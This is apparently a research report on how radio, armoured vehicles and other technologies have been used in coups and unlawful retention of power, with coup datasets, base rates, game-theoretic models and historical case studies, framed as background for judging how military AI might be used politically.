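# How new military and communications technologies have been used in coups and to keep rulers in power, and what the record suggests about military AI

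## Coups, holding on to power, and how the cases are counted

A coup d'état is an illegal attempt by soldiers or others inside the state to remove its ruler. Coups peaked in the late 1960s and early 1970s, when they changed governments about as often as elections did, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*. Rulers also break the law to stay in power, by annulling elections, shutting parliaments and sending troops against crowds.

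Coup plotters and rulers have both used whatever equipment the state owned at the time, some of it new. Radio transmitters, tanks and military aircraft have all been used in coups, and television, telephone networks, cameras and armed drones came later. Armed forces are now adopting artificial intelligence in software that picks out targets, sifts surveillance data or steers uncrewed vehicles. Earlier technologies are the obvious guide to how soon, if ever, someone will use AI to topple a government or keep one in place. But the lessons drawn from them depend on how the cases are counted, and scholars disagree even on how many coups there have been.

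### Coup attempts and their neighbours

The most widely used definition comes from Powell and Thyne's 2011 article *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, which defines a coup attempt as an "illegal and overt" bid by soldiers or other state elites to remove the sitting chief executive. A police revolt in Nepal over food rations was a mutiny rather than a coup attempt, because it never threatened the prime minister. The Tanzanian army's removal of Idi Amin from Uganda in 1979 doesn't count because the main actors were foreign. Iran in 1953 does count because Iranians carried out the plot, even though the CIA was behind it. The definition also covers civilians such as Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, who led an attempt in 1962 that failed for lack of army support. Counting only attempts led by soldiers would exclude his attempt and others that civilians start and the army then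 ignores, which would bias the data towards successes.

"Overt" shuts out plots and rumours. Governments have reasons to invent those, and newspapers often miss the real ones.

Powell and Thyne count a coup attempt as successful if the perpetrators seize power and hold it for at least seven days. They therefore count the 1991 Soviet coup, which deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days, as a failure. They concede that a week is somewhat arbitrary, but prefer it to asking whether the plotters installed a government of their own choosing, because that requires knowing what the plotters wanted. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014), the main modern study of why coups succeed, uses a slightly different test. Its definition, quoted in Anderson's *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (2016), requires that some members of the military, police or security forces take part and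 that the new government differ in substance from the old one.

A mutiny can be hard to distinguish from a coup attempt, as it was in Niger on 29 August 2026, when soldiers fought forces loyal to the ruling junta for several hours in the capital, Niamey. The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026) called this a mutiny and cited state media on "hundreds of disaffected soldiers". allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) called it an apparent attempt to seize power. The evidence in *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (Ehigiator, 2026) seems to fit the second reading better. A security source described an attempt to enter the presidential palace, and national television went off the air for just over an hour. Powell and Thyne tentatively recorded the event as a coup attempt the same day.

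In a self-coup, a sitting leader illegally takes powers from other institutions or stays beyond the lawful term. Powell and Thyne removed 52 such events from their candidate list because the leader was the perpetrator, not the target. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, built a separate database of self-coups and complained that researchers disagree even about where and when they have happened. Goldsmith verified 147 between 1950 and 2022, or about two a year. Self-coups are hard to distinguish from routine authoritarian practices such as purges. Singh treats the Ghanaian ruler Acheampong's 1975 purge of mid-level officers as a self-coup. *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, in The Strategy Bridge, objects that nearly all autocrats purge, and that a category including every purge would be useless. That seems right, so this report counts a purge as a self-coup only if the ruler also strips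 another institution of its powers.

Irregular retention is the wider term for keeping power by any unlawful or coercive means: self-coups, annulled elections and the forcible suppression of mass protest. Three other kinds of event are closely related to coups and irregular retention, and some cases of each could be classified either way.

- **Revolution** comes from outside the state. In the Philippines in 2001 a protest movement brought down President Joseph Estrada, but army commanders had also said they would no longer follow his orders. The Institute for Advanced Study calls that a "new coup". Under the Powell and Thyne definition it turns on whether the commanders' refusal was an illegal attempt to unseat him or a passive response to the crowd.
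- **Civil war** sets an organised rebel force against the government. When the FMLN guerrillas launched their first major offensive in El Salvador in 1981, their leaders urged soldiers to defect. Had a garrison joined them, the event would have been partly a coup attempt. Powell and Thyne found no sector of the government that did. Confusion runs in the other direction too, and they identified 38 events in the Uppsala/PRIO armed-conflict data, a standard list of wars, that they would call coups.
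- **Routine policing** enforces the law without deciding who rules. In October 2000 the Haitian government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged coup plot. If the plot was real, the arrests were police work. If officials made it up to remove rivals, they were irregular retention, and outsiders can seldom tell.

### How many, and how often

Powell and Thyne built their list from fourteen earlier ones, which together held 2,141 entries. After they matched up entries that lacked full dates, 1,259 alleged coups remained to check, and they kept 450. The cases they rejected included 171 for which they found no evidence that anything had happened, 167 in which nobody had openly moved against the government, and 153 that were insurgent fighting. They added seven cases that no earlier list contained, for a total of 457 attempts in 94 states between 1950 and 2010. Of these, 227 (49.7%)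 succeeded.

The other large dataset is the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois. Its current version, 2.2.2 of February 2026, lists 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026: 472 realized coups, 408 attempted coups and 281 conspiracies. It lists more events than Powell and Thyne mostly because it includes conspiracies, starts five years earlier and accepts a broader range of perpetrators, including sitting leaders. It classifies the attack on the US Capitol of 6 January 2021 as both a coup by dissidents and a coup by the incumbent. Excluding conspiracies, 54% of its events succeeded, which is close to the Powell and Thyne figure.

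Totals also grow when nothing new has happened. The Cline Center counted 1,000 events in version 2.1.3, which ran to the end of 2023. Two years later it had 161 more. According to its release notes, 66 of these were events that Powell and Thyne had rejected, 47 came from a third dataset called Colpus, and 48 came from annual reviews. Conspiracies make up nearly half of the net increase. The higher total is therefore not evidence of a wave of coups.

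A separate dataset of coup leaders, by Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2023), in *Coup leaders*, lands near Powell and Thyne.

| Dataset | Years | Events | Successful | Main difference in scope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Powell and Thyne | 1950–2010 | 457 | 227 | Overt attempts by people within the state |
| Cline Center | 1945–early 2026 | 1,161 | 472 | Adds conspiracies and self-coups |
| Eschenauer-Engler and Herre | 1950–2020 | 474 | – | Coups sorted by who led them |
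| Goldsmith | 1950–2022 | 147 | – | Self-coups only |

Every source agrees that coup attempts have become rarer. In the Democracy Paradox interview *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh put the Cold War rate at around ten a year. The Institute for Advanced Study gives about a dozen a year for the 1970s and four or five for the first years after 2010. The Powell and Thyne data imply a lower recent rate. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, a later study using those data, counts 491 attempts since 1950, about half of them successful. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) still gave the total as "more than 490". Subtracting the dataset's earlier total leaves about 34 attempts over roughly fifteen years, or a little over two a year, though revisions to older entries make this estimate rough.

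Coup attempts rose above the average in 2021 and 2022, when six succeeded and three failed within twelve months. Singh argued in *The Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022) that this was coincidence among countries already prone to coups, and that there was no sign of a return to Cold War levels. Attempts have continued since. Intelpoint's *While Sudan records the highest coup attempts in Africa* reports that an elite unit in Madagascar ousted the president in October 2025. The magazine ADF reported a failed attempt in Benin, and an attempt in Niger followed. The best figure for now is probably two to five attempts in an ordinary year, but this may change because Powell and Thyne have announced substantial revisions to their data.

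The risk of a coup attempt is the number of attempts divided by the number of chances for one to occur, usually measured in country-years (one country observed for one year). *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* counts 491 coups in more than 12,000 country-years, or about four attempts per hundred. This is a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in a defined set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. If the reference class includes only the years since 2010, with two attempts a year among some 195 countries, the base rate drops to about one per hundred. Both rates are correct for their reference classes, so anyone forecasting has to say which class the new case belongs to.

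### Three ways of seeing a coup

Whether a new technology should matter depends on what decides a coup. Singh sets out three views on this, and *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reviews them at length.

The oldest account treats a coup as a battle, which the more capable side wins. Its best-known statement is Edward Luttwak's 1968 handbook, which stresses speed, secrecy and tactical skill. On this account, a new weapon's importance depends on how much force it adds and who holds it. We would then expect the weapon to be used politically soon after an important unit received it, and outcomes to depend on who had the better equipment. We would also expect rulers to give it to their most loyal troops as a form of coup-proofing, the general name for measures that make coups harder, such as rival armed units and loyalty-based promotion.

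On the second view, a coup is a violent election among the officers. Officers back the side they agree with, and the side with more support wins, so better guns should change little. A technology would matter if it changed opinions, spread arguments to people who had not heard them, or let a ruler identify disaffected officers before they could act.

Singh rejects both views and sees a coup as a coordination game. Good Authority quotes his definition of such games: "situations in which each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing". Officers fear ending up on the losing side and fear a civil war within their own army, so each tries to guess what the rest will do. A plotter wins by "making a fact", Singh's term for convincing other soldiers that the coup has already succeeded, so that they join or stand aside.

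An example with made-up payoffs shows the mechanism. Two officers must each back the coup or the government. If they split, both get 0. An officer who prefers the government gets 2 if both back it and 1 if both back the coup. Let *p* be the probability he assigns to the other officer backing the coup. His expected payoff is *p* from joining the coup and 2(1 − *p*) from staying loyal, so he joins once *p* passes two-thirds. An officer who prefers the coup gets 2 if both back it and 1 if both back the government, so he joins once *p* passes one-third. Even an officer who dislikes the plot will therefore join if he thinks the other is likely enough to do so.

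On this account, a technology matters when it changes what officers believe about one another. One radio station that everybody hears is ideal for a plotter, and much more useful than a dozen rival channels, which is why Singh emphasizes broadcasting. A tank outside the palace can be effective without firing a shot, because it shows that a regiment has joined the coup. Weapons that need few people to run them reduce the number of soldiers whom anyone has to convince. The model implies that with few enough soldiers, the coordination problem might almost disappear, making a coup more like a battle.

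The third model, coordination, looks like the best single model of the three, though force and conviction both help to set what officers expect. Singh tested it on coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and on interviews with participants in Ghana, many of whom told him that their own politics had little to do with the side they chose. But Sutton (2016), in a review also titled *Seizing Power*, points out that the statistical case rests on two correlates, the rank of the plotters and the outcomes of past coups. Generals succeed more often than captains, but that could be because people believe generals or because generals command more troops, as in the battle model. Orbach objects that seven of the eight case studies are Ghanaian and that the sample leaves out everything before 1950. He cites Tokyo in February 1936, when junior officers held much of the city centre and some undecided officers had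 begun to lean their way until the emperor ordered the revolt put down. Once his wish was clear, no one who mattered could go on supporting the rebels. Beliefs about others shifted, as Singh would predict, but they did so because of what the whole army thought an emperor was.

### Measuring a lag

There appears to be no ready-made dataset of the delay between a technology's arrival and its political use, so this report defines its own terms. Fielding is the first year a state has a technology in regular service, excluding prototypes. For civilian media, it is the first year of regular public service. First political use is the first documented use in a coup attempt, in resisting one, or in irregular retention of power. The lag is the number of years between fielding and first political use, either worldwide or within one country. If no political use has happened yet, the case is right-censored,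 meaning that only a minimum lag is known.

A technology counts as used only if someone actually used it, so plans are excluded. For example, Orbach mentions a society of Japanese officers who planned in the early 1930s to kill the country's political leadership with naval bombers and poison gas, but gave up when senior generals turned against them. Because they only intended to use aircraft, their plot does not mark the start or end of any period measured here. Only some uses are decisive, meaning that the outcome would probably have been different without them. Historians of the same coup may well disagree about whether a use was decisive, because they have to judge what would have happened otherwise.

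These choices can largely determine the result. A hypothetical country fields transport helicopters in 1960. In 1963 its president annuls an election, and helicopters circle the capital that week. In 1968 police arrest officers who had planned to fly to the palace. In 1971 a coup attempt begins, and helicopters bring loyal troops to a ministry that the rebels were already abandoning. In 1980 an airlift saves the president from another attempt.

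The lag is 3 years if a show of force counts as use, 8 if plans count but displays do not, 11 if only use in an actual coup attempt counts, and 20 if only decisive use counts. Under the definition above, it is 3 years if records show that the president ordered the flights to frighten his opponents, and 11 if the pilots were only training. If a neighbouring country had flown such helicopters since 1950, the worldwide lag would be ten years longer than the national one, provided nobody else had used them politically first.

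The seven technologies compared here are broadcast radio, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft, television and phones, internet shutdowns, surveillance systems and armed drones. They span about a century and include both weapons and means of communication. Internet shutdowns are really a practice, so their fielding date is a matter of convention. The list was drawn from memory, and all seven came to mind because people already associate them with coups or repression. This is a serious bias, because technologies famous for political use are easier to remember than those never used that way. Sonar, naval mines and field radar have served armed forces for generations, but hardly anyone would name them when asked about the overthrow of governments. The list will therefore make political use look more common, and probably quicker, than it would be for a new military technology picked at random.

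## Radio stations as the first target of coups

Historians usually date regular public broadcasting from November 1920, when the station KDKA in Pittsburgh broadcast American election results. Rebels had used radio before then. Insurgents in Dublin announced their republic by wireless at Easter 1916, and the Bolsheviks sent proclamations from the cruiser *Aurora* in Petrograd in 1917. But both groups transmitted in Morse code, which trained operators could read but ordinary soldiers could not, so neither case counts as broadcasting.

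Austria's first public broadcaster, RAVAG, began transmitting on 1 October 1924 from the attic of the former War Ministry in Vienna. According to the House of Austrian History's page *1924*, about 11,000 households in and around the city held licences at the start and around 100,000 a few months later. RAVAG's founder, Oskar Czeija, had planned it as a monopoly, so anyone who captured its studio could speak to every listener in the country.

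Austrian Nazis seized a radio station during their attempted coup on 25 July 1934. Austria-Forum's *Juliputsch 1934* describes how 154 SS men disguised as soldiers and policemen attacked the chancellery and fatally wounded the chancellor, Engelbert Dollfuss. A second group forced its way into the Austrian broadcaster RAVAG and broadcast a false bulletin that Dollfuss had handed over the government to Anton Rintelen, the plotters' candidate. Early reports of the seizure were confused, and Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Nazi Revolt Crushed in Austria* placed the station outside Vienna, although the studio had been in the city's First District since 1926. In United Press Association's *Radio Station Seizure*, a London newspaper's correspondent relayed the account of a woman living opposite, who had watched eight youths shoot the policeman at the door. Up to 1,000 police and militiamen with machine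 guns then surrounded the youths.

The plotters meant the bulletin as a signal to Nazis elsewhere in Austria, and it seems to have worked as one, because fighting broke out in several provinces and lasted for days. The bulletin did not win over the army. Ministers who had escaped capture formed an emergency government and threatened to storm the chancellery, so the claim that power had changed hands was discredited the same day. By 29 July Austria had a new cabinet under Kurt Schuschnigg, according to *Austria 1918-1938*, a chronology by DÖW, the Austrian resistance archive.

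The Vienna attack only loosely fits the definition of a coup attempt, because most of the attackers came from outside the state, though it involved at least one member of the state elite, Rintelen, who was Austria's ambassador in Rome. If the case counts, the lag is 14 years worldwide and 10 within Austria. Both figures are upper limits, because an earlier case would shorten them. A good candidate is the revolt at Mäntsälä, Finland, in March 1932, when President Pehr Evind Svinhufvud went on the radio to tell armed right-wing rebels to go home, and most of them did. If that revolt was a coup attempt, the first use of radio in a coup attempt was to resist it, and the worldwide lag falls to 12 years. The lag could be shorter still, because soldiers overthrew the governments of Argentina, Brazil and Peru in 1930, when all three countries already had stations, and radio may well have played some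 part.

Rulers' use of radio to keep power unlawfully is harder to date, because no single broadcast marks when propaganda begins to serve that purpose. Dollfuss had governed without parliament since March 1933, and hdgö describes Austrian radio as an open propaganda tool from 1934.

### Why one transmitter mattered

A coup usually begins with a few units on the move and most of the army in barracks, unsure what is happening. In a July 2016 radio interview for On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers' Handbook*, Naunihal Singh explained how a broadcast affects those other units. The plotters first make it doubtful that the government is still in charge, then announce that they have taken over. They speak as "the military", although the coup is a fight between factions of it. They usually claim control before they have it, and they gain it if enough commanders believe them.

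Plotters could also claim victory by messenger or telephone, but a broadcast lets each listener know that others have heard the claim too. An officer who hears it on the national station knows that the officers in the next barracks heard it at the same moment, and that they know he heard it. Game theorists call this common knowledge. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* traces Singh's use of the idea to Michael Chwe's work.

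In the earlier example, the reluctant officer joins only if he puts the chance of the other joining above two-thirds, while the keen one needs only one-third. Suppose the plotters send each man a private message, each message has a 60% chance of arriving, independently of the other, and an officer who hears nothing stays loyal. Even if the reluctant officer gets his message and believes it, he can't put the chance of the other man joining above 60%, so he stays loyal. The keen officer can work this out, so he stays loyal too, and the coup fails even if both messages arrive.

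If a station broadcasts the same words and each man knows the other is listening, the 60% ceiling no longer applies, and both may join. They may also both stay loyal, if each suspects that the other was unconvinced. Because either outcome is possible, Singh pays close attention to who speaks and what he says. A general who gives his name and takes charge in person is risking his life, so listeners infer that he expects to win. On this view, news that everyone who matters has already joined the coup sways listeners much more than arguments about the government's crimes.

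Plotters could once take control of broadcasts easily because the government owned the only broadcaster. In 2016, Singh was unsure whether social media could replace that broadcaster. He said Twitter is very good at spreading information, "but it spreads it privately."

### Rank, success and what the statistics leave out

Singh's statistics cover all 471 coup attempts he could identify between 1950 and 2000. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) reports that 238 of these succeeded. Singh sorted the attempts by the rank at which they began. Coups from the top usually involve generals. Coups from the middle are led by majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels, who command the fighting units, and coups from the bottom by anyone from private to captain. The middle and bottom together account for 197 attempts. Singh attributes the generals' higher success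 rate to soft power, the connections and standing that let them control what other officers hear.

Albrecht and colleagues' own data cover 477 coup attempts from 1950 to 2017. Officers who belonged to the political elite succeeded 76.4% of the time (roughly 146 of 191 attempts), and all other officers 29% (roughly 83 of 286). The researchers classify officers by political position, whatever their rank. Colonel Nasser counts as an outsider when he overthrew the Egyptian monarchy in 1952, but as an insider in 1954, when he sat on the ruling junta and pushed General Naguib aside. At least 49 of the outsiders' coups had a general among the plotters, which makes Sutton's rival explanation, that generals win because they command more troops, a little less convincing. It doesn't rule that explanation out, because insiders such as defence ministers and chiefs of staff also have plenty of troops.

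Selection also complicates comparisons of success rates. Capozza, in *When Coups Win*, argues that plotters move only once their prospects justify the risk of hanging, so the success rate measures how much risk they will accept. On that reasoning, a general with a comfortable post may wait for better odds than a desperate captain would, and the gap between their success rates would be weak evidence about soft power.

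None of these numbers measures the effect of radio. Singh's two correlates, rank and the outcomes of earlier coups, don't show who held the transmitter. Earlier outcomes may also be a poor measure of what officers expect. Singh told Democracy Paradox that officers look at the last coup and reason that if it worked, others will back this one. Beth Rabinowitz, reviewing Singh's book for The Strategy Bridge, argues that they could just as easily blame an earlier failure on incompetent plotters. A direct test would compare the success rates of attempts with and without a broadcast, among plotters of similar strength. Without that test, the argument for radio depends on individual coups.

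### Accra, 1966 and 1967

Singh's seven Ghanaian cases run from 1967 to 1981. The coup just before them, against President Kwame Nkrumah in February 1966, is useful for studying the mechanism because its timing is fairly well known.

At four in the morning on Wednesday 23 February, 600 soldiers began to leave Tamale, in northern Ghana, for the south. They believed they were on a test exercise and did not know where they were going. The exercise was to become an operation at four the next morning, according to a plotter's book quoted in the Legon Observer (1967), a Ghanaian periodical. The book gives the plotters' objectives as "Radio Ghana, Flagstaff House and Osu Castle", which were the national broadcaster and two seats of Nkrumah's government. Nkrumah was out of the country, on his way to Hanoi.

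Colonel Emmanuel Kotoka went on the radio shortly before dawn on the 24th, within about two hours of the start of the coup. The political scientist Dowse quotes him as announcing that "the Military, in cooperation with the Ghana police" had taken over the government. Kotoka dissolved parliament, dismissed Nkrumah and all his ministers, and disbanded the ruling party. Nkrumah's guards at Flagstaff House were still resisting and held out for some hours more. But a garrison elsewhere in Ghana would have heard a brigade commander describe the takeover as complete and supported by both the army and the police, with no mention of any fighting.

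The plotters also used the authority of a more senior officer. Africa Report (1966) lists a major and two colonels as the main military conspirators and attributes the coup to younger, middle-rank officers. They chose General Joseph Ankrah, a former army chief whom Nkrumah had retired and whom the soldiers respected, to head the new government.

The Wire's *Radio in Ghana* traces broadcasting in the country to 1935, under a British governor, 31 years before the 1966 coup. Ghana was a colony for the first 22 of those years, and the coup came nine years after independence in 1957.

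Fourteen months later a much weaker group tried the same thing. On 17 April 1967 Lieutenant S. B. Arthur took over the national station and played a Nigerian song called "Guitar Boy", which, according to Pambazuka News, gave the attempt its nickname. The rebels killed Kotoka. Singh thinks they came close to winning because the broadcasts created a "fog of coup" that discouraged senior officers from opposing them. Rabinowitz points out in The Strategy Bridge that the attempt ended when mid-level officers loyal to the government confronted and arrested the plotters, which suggests to her that loyalty mattered more than messaging.

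Both accounts can be right, but about different hours of the day. A lieutenant would normally have had no hope of keeping generals from intervening. Arthur apparently managed it for a while, so the radio probably gave him time, but he had no way to use it. Kotoka, by contrast, had gone on the air with a brigade behind him, the police as partners and a general ready to take over.

### When more than one side is on the air

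In May 2015, Burundi had several radio stations and few other sources of news. Radio was the main source, and only 1.3% of the population used the internet in 2013, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Amid violence in Burundi, radio stations attacked* (2015). Protests had begun in April because President Pierre Nkurunziza decided to seek a third term. On 27 April, the government forced the private station Radio Publique Africaine off the air after it covered the protests, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Burundi coup* reports.

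The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Burundi* (2015) gives a day-by-day account of the coup attempt. On the afternoon of 13 May, while President Nkurunziza was in Tanzania, General Godefroid Niyombare told journalists in a barracks that he was dismissing the president, then repeated the announcement on a private station, Radio Isanganiro. Crowds filled the streets of the capital, Bujumbura, to celebrate. About an hour later, the president's Twitter account carried a message that the coup had failed. That evening Niyombare said on the radio that he had "a lot" of support in the army and police. The army chief, Prime Niyongabo, said on the state broadcaster, RTNB, that loyal forces had stopped the coup during the night, and ordered the mutineers to surrender.

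Undecided officers had therefore heard two generals make opposite claims, each on a working transmitter. On 14 May the president's presumed supporters tried to take one of the generals off the air. They attacked the country's four most popular private outlets, and men in police uniforms threw a grenade at one of them, Radio Bonesha FM, and shot up its equipment (Human Rights Watch 2015). RTNB was then the only broadcaster left (The World 2016), and rival soldiers fought over it with heavy weapons. Loyalist troops told reporters that they had beaten off two major attacks (Space War). The deputy coup leader, Cyrille Ndayirukiye, conceded defeat that day.

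The private stations had let Niyombare announce a coup without capturing anything, so other officers could infer little about his strength from the announcement. After loyalists wrecked those stations, RTNB was worth fighting over again, much as Radio Ghana would have been in 1966. But it isn't clear that capturing the station would have saved the plotters. Ndayirukiye blamed the defeat on "an overpowering military determination to support the system in power", which suggests that most of the army had already decided to back the government.

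In September 2015 the presidential guard of Burkina Faso arrested the interim president and prime minister, and an officer announced on state television that the transitional government was finished. Guardsmen also attacked private radio stations to silence them. Opponents of the coup set up a pirate station, Radio Résistance, on which the speaker of the transitional parliament, Chérif Sy, called for resistance. Protesters put up barricades, regular army units marched on the capital, and within about a week the president was back in office. The army's march was probably decisive, but the pirate station helped the protesters organise. It also let any officer with a radio hear that the guard had failed to silence its opponents, which undercut the claim that the transitional government was finished.

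### Cause or symptom

Rabinowitz raises a harder problem for the whole argument. Plotters with wide support in the army may find it easier to take and hold the station, because the guards let them in or nobody comes to throw them out. The broadcast would then show that the coup was going well without helping it succeed.

A hypothetical example shows how misleading the pattern could be. Suppose there are 100 coup attempts, half of them well supported and half poorly supported. The well-supported ones succeed 70% of the time and the others 20%, whether or not the plotters broadcast. Suppose also that 80% of the well-supported plotters capture the station and broadcast, compared with 30% of the poorly supported ones. Of the 55 attempts with a broadcast, 31 succeed, or 56%. Of the 45 without one, 14 succeed, or 31%. Broadcasting would appear to nearly double the chance of success, but the rates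 differ only because well-supported plotters capture the station more often.

The cases so far suggest that real coups are only partly like this. Eight youths took RAVAG without the backing of a regiment, and a lieutenant took Radio Ghana, so capturing a station doesn't reliably show that the plotters have support. Arthur's case also suggests that a broadcast can have some effect of its own, if only for a few hours. But both attempts failed, as did the one in Turkey in 2016 despite its broadcast on state television, so holding the transmitter does not guarantee success.

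The German officers who tried to kill Hitler on 20 July 1944, by contrast, never got control of the radio stations. Orbach, a historian of the German resistance, says that the conspirators swayed many officers early that afternoon by assuring them that the whole army had joined the coup. Then Goebbels announced on the radio that Hitler was alive, and even supporters began to desert. Radio mattered a good deal that day, mostly because it spread this news, which the plotters could not refute. Capturing a transmitter might have delayed the news, but Orbach doubts that this would have been enough, because both sides assumed that soldiers would not turn against a living Hitler.

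### After the monopoly

In a new preface to *Coup d'État*, his 1968 handbook, Edward Luttwak (2016) argues that plotters "cannot expect to gain much these days" by seizing the radio station. Even very small countries may now have a dozen broadcasters, and broadcasting of any kind matters less as people turn to social media.

Plotters still seize state broadcasters. Early on 15 November 2017, after Zimbabwean soldiers occupied the national broadcaster's headquarters, Major General Sibusiso Moyo appeared on state television in uniform. He said the army was pursuing criminals around President Robert Mugabe and denied that this was a military takeover. Mugabe resigned six days later. In Burkina Faso, soldiers used state television to announce the coup of 24 January 2022, which brought Lieutenant Colonel Paul-Henri Damiba to power. Other soldiers announced his removal on state television on 30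 September.

Luttwak is right that the official channel has lost its monopoly, so plotters who seize it no longer control what everybody hears. But a government normally guards its broadcaster, so officers who appear there show that they got past the guards or that the guards joined them. People can then share the clip on social media. The audience now also includes foreign governments. Singh told Democracy Paradox that coup leaders used to boast that soldiers would govern better, and now often insist that there has been no coup, because they fear sanctions and the loss of aid. Moyo's statement closely fits that description.

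Zimbabwe is weak evidence that the broadcast itself had much effect. The army's top command was behind the operation, so the capture of the station may have been only the symptom that Rabinowitz describes. The second Burkinabe coup of 2022 is more informative. The new leader, Ibrahim Traoré, was only a captain, and Damiba did not give up when the soldiers went on television. The outcome was uncertain for two days, and Damiba used the presidency's Facebook page to urge the soldiers to come to their senses. Traoré's men returned to state television and accused him of preparing a counterattack from a French base, which France denied. Damiba resigned on 2 October.

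## Tanks and armoured cars

Since 1917, many coup plotters have used armoured vehicles to get their men to the radio stations and palaces they wanted to seize. A few armies tried out armoured cars before the First World War, and Italy took some to Libya in 1911–12. Larger units date from 1914, when Belgium, Britain, France and Russia sent armoured cars to the front. Tanks run on tracks and can cross trenches. Britain first used them in battle on the Somme on 15 September 1916.

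### From Petrograd to Bangkok

In March 1917, mutinous soldiers drove armoured cars through Petrograd during the revolution that ended the Tsar's rule. The Bolshevik seizure of power that November comes closer to a coup attempt, because much of the force behind it came from the city's garrison, although the party was outside the government. Both sides wanted the armoured cars, but neither could count on the crews. The American journalist John Reed watched the crews argue in a riding school over whether to stay neutral, before a Bolshevik speaker won most of them over. If the November seizure counts, the lag is three years, both worldwide and in Russia. Counting from Italy's use of a few cars in Libya would add two or three years.

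On 13 March 1920 a German naval brigade marched into Berlin to install Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, as chancellor, and armoured cars appeared in the city's streets. The army's leaders would not send troops against the brigade, and General Hans von Seeckt is supposed to have said that the army does not fire on the army. The plotters therefore took the capital without a battle, but a general strike and civil servants who ignored their orders forced them out within days.

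A year earlier, volunteer units fighting for the German government had used armoured cars and a few tanks, some of them captured from the British, against the revolts and strikes of early 1919. These units both fought armed insurgents, which counts as civil war, and broke strikes, which counts as irregular retention. If the case is included as irregular retention, tanks were first used politically three years after Britain fielded them and about one year after Germany did.

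The earliest well-documented use of tanks in a coup attempt seems to be by the Brazilian government in 1924. On 5 July army officers in São Paulo rebelled to bring down President Artur Bernardes. About a thousand men on each side fought over the city for four days, until the state governor and his troops withdrew. The federal government returned with 14,000 to 15,000 men, more than 100 guns, ten aircraft and eleven tanks, and the rebels left the city on 28 July. Tanks had first been used in battle eight years earlier, and Brazil had bought French tanks in 1921, about three years before the revolt. The tanks were hardly decisive, since the loyalists outnumbered the rebels by about five to one and relied mostly on artillery.

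The earliest coup found for this report in which the plotters had tanks took place in Siam on 24 June 1932, sixteen years after tanks were first used in battle, at the Somme. There may well be earlier cases, because several countries whose armies had tanks had coups in the 1920s. The plotters, a group of officers and civilians who wanted to end the absolute monarchy, had no armour when the night began. Most of Bangkok's armoured vehicles were in the barracks of a royal guard cavalry regiment. Before dawn Colonel Phraya Songsuradet walked in with a few companions, falsely claimed that a Chinese uprising was under way, and scolded the duty officer for sleeping through it. In the confusion the plotters arrested the regiment's commander and sent the vehicles, including some tanks, to the square in front of the throne hall.

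Other troops came to the square because they had heard there would be an exercise. At about six o'clock Colonel Phraya Phahon climbed onto a tank and read a declaration that the absolute monarchy was over. He was bluffing, because the princes who ran the government were still at home and the outcome depended on arresting them. But loyal units stayed in their barracks, and by eight the plotters had won. The only casualty was a general, slightly wounded while resisting arrest.

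This is what Singh means by "making a fact". The impression it gave was largely false, since many of the soldiers on parade did not know they were in a coup. The raid on the barracks also left the princes with little armour to send against the plotters, which may have mattered more than anything the tanks did in the square.

### Athens, April 1967

The Greek coup of 21 April 1967 is probably the best example of armour winning a capital almost without a fight. It was led by Colonels George Papadopoulos and Nikolaos Makarezos and Brigadier Stylianos Pattakos, who commanded the armour training centre just outside Athens. The CIA's *The Greek Junta* (1967), a memorandum written a month later, called Pattakos's part crucial because he commanded the tank and infantry units stationed there. His tanks were the only ones near the city, so nobody could bring up others to oppose them.

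Troops began moving at about two in the morning, and by 3:30 the plotters had succeeded, according to Proto Thema's *45 years since the Colonels’ Junta*. It attributes their success partly to the presence of large combat units in Athens. At about five King Constantine told the American defence attaché, "They are headed this way for me." An hour later the plotters used the king's name without his permission to broadcast that the armed forces had taken over. That afternoon the American ambassador reported no sign of resistance (Talbot, 1967, *Telegram From the Embassy in Greece to the Department of State*). He thought a small army group had acted without the high command and that the service chiefs had then joined.

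Besides tanks, the Greek colonels used an existing army plan for rounding up communists and other suspects in an emergency. *Kong Konstantin og det græske oberststyre*, a Danish study of the king and the colonels, describes how King Constantine had endorsed such planning, so that by the end of 1966 he could have started a coup himself with a single order. The colonels used the plan first, and officers across Greece carried out what looked like proper instructions.

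How much the tanks contributed to the coup's success depends on when the army's chief of staff, Grigorios Spandidakis, changed sides. In some accounts, the colonels recruited him at the last minute and sent out the orders in his name, which would mean that his authority explains much of their success. According to the CIA, he joined after the coup had succeeded, and according to the Danish study, he gave in to a fait accompli. In that version, the colonels used the tanks before they had his support. Talbot's telegram fits that version better, though he called his impression tentative.

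Constantine tried to reverse the result on 13 December 1967. He flew to Kavala, about 200 miles north of Athens, to take command of the troops near the Turkish border and march south. Time's *Greece* describes a cheering crowd and two tanks as his guard of honour. But the junta had placed loyal junior officers on the staffs of generals it distrusted. Major Nicholas Petanis raced to Kavala with a column of tanks from a border base, and he and other junior officers arrested the king's three main supporters among the generals. Dawn's *Greek king flees to Rome* lists the commander of the 20th Armoured Division among the arrested.

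The king therefore had an armoured division only on paper, while a major controlled its tanks. Rank didn't help the generals, because the officers between them and the crews obeyed someone else. Neither side wanted a battle. In December, Talbot reported in another *Telegram From the Embassy in Greece to the Department of State* that Papadopoulos had asked him to do everything possible to avoid bloodshed. The king left for Rome.

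### What armour adds and what it costs

Armoured vehicles let soldiers cross a city under rifle fire, and their guns can break a defended position, as tanks helped to do at the presidential palace in Santiago in 1973. They also frighten people. In Athens the tanks deterred resistance without anyone having to be shot, because people could see that they would be fighting tanks with rifles.

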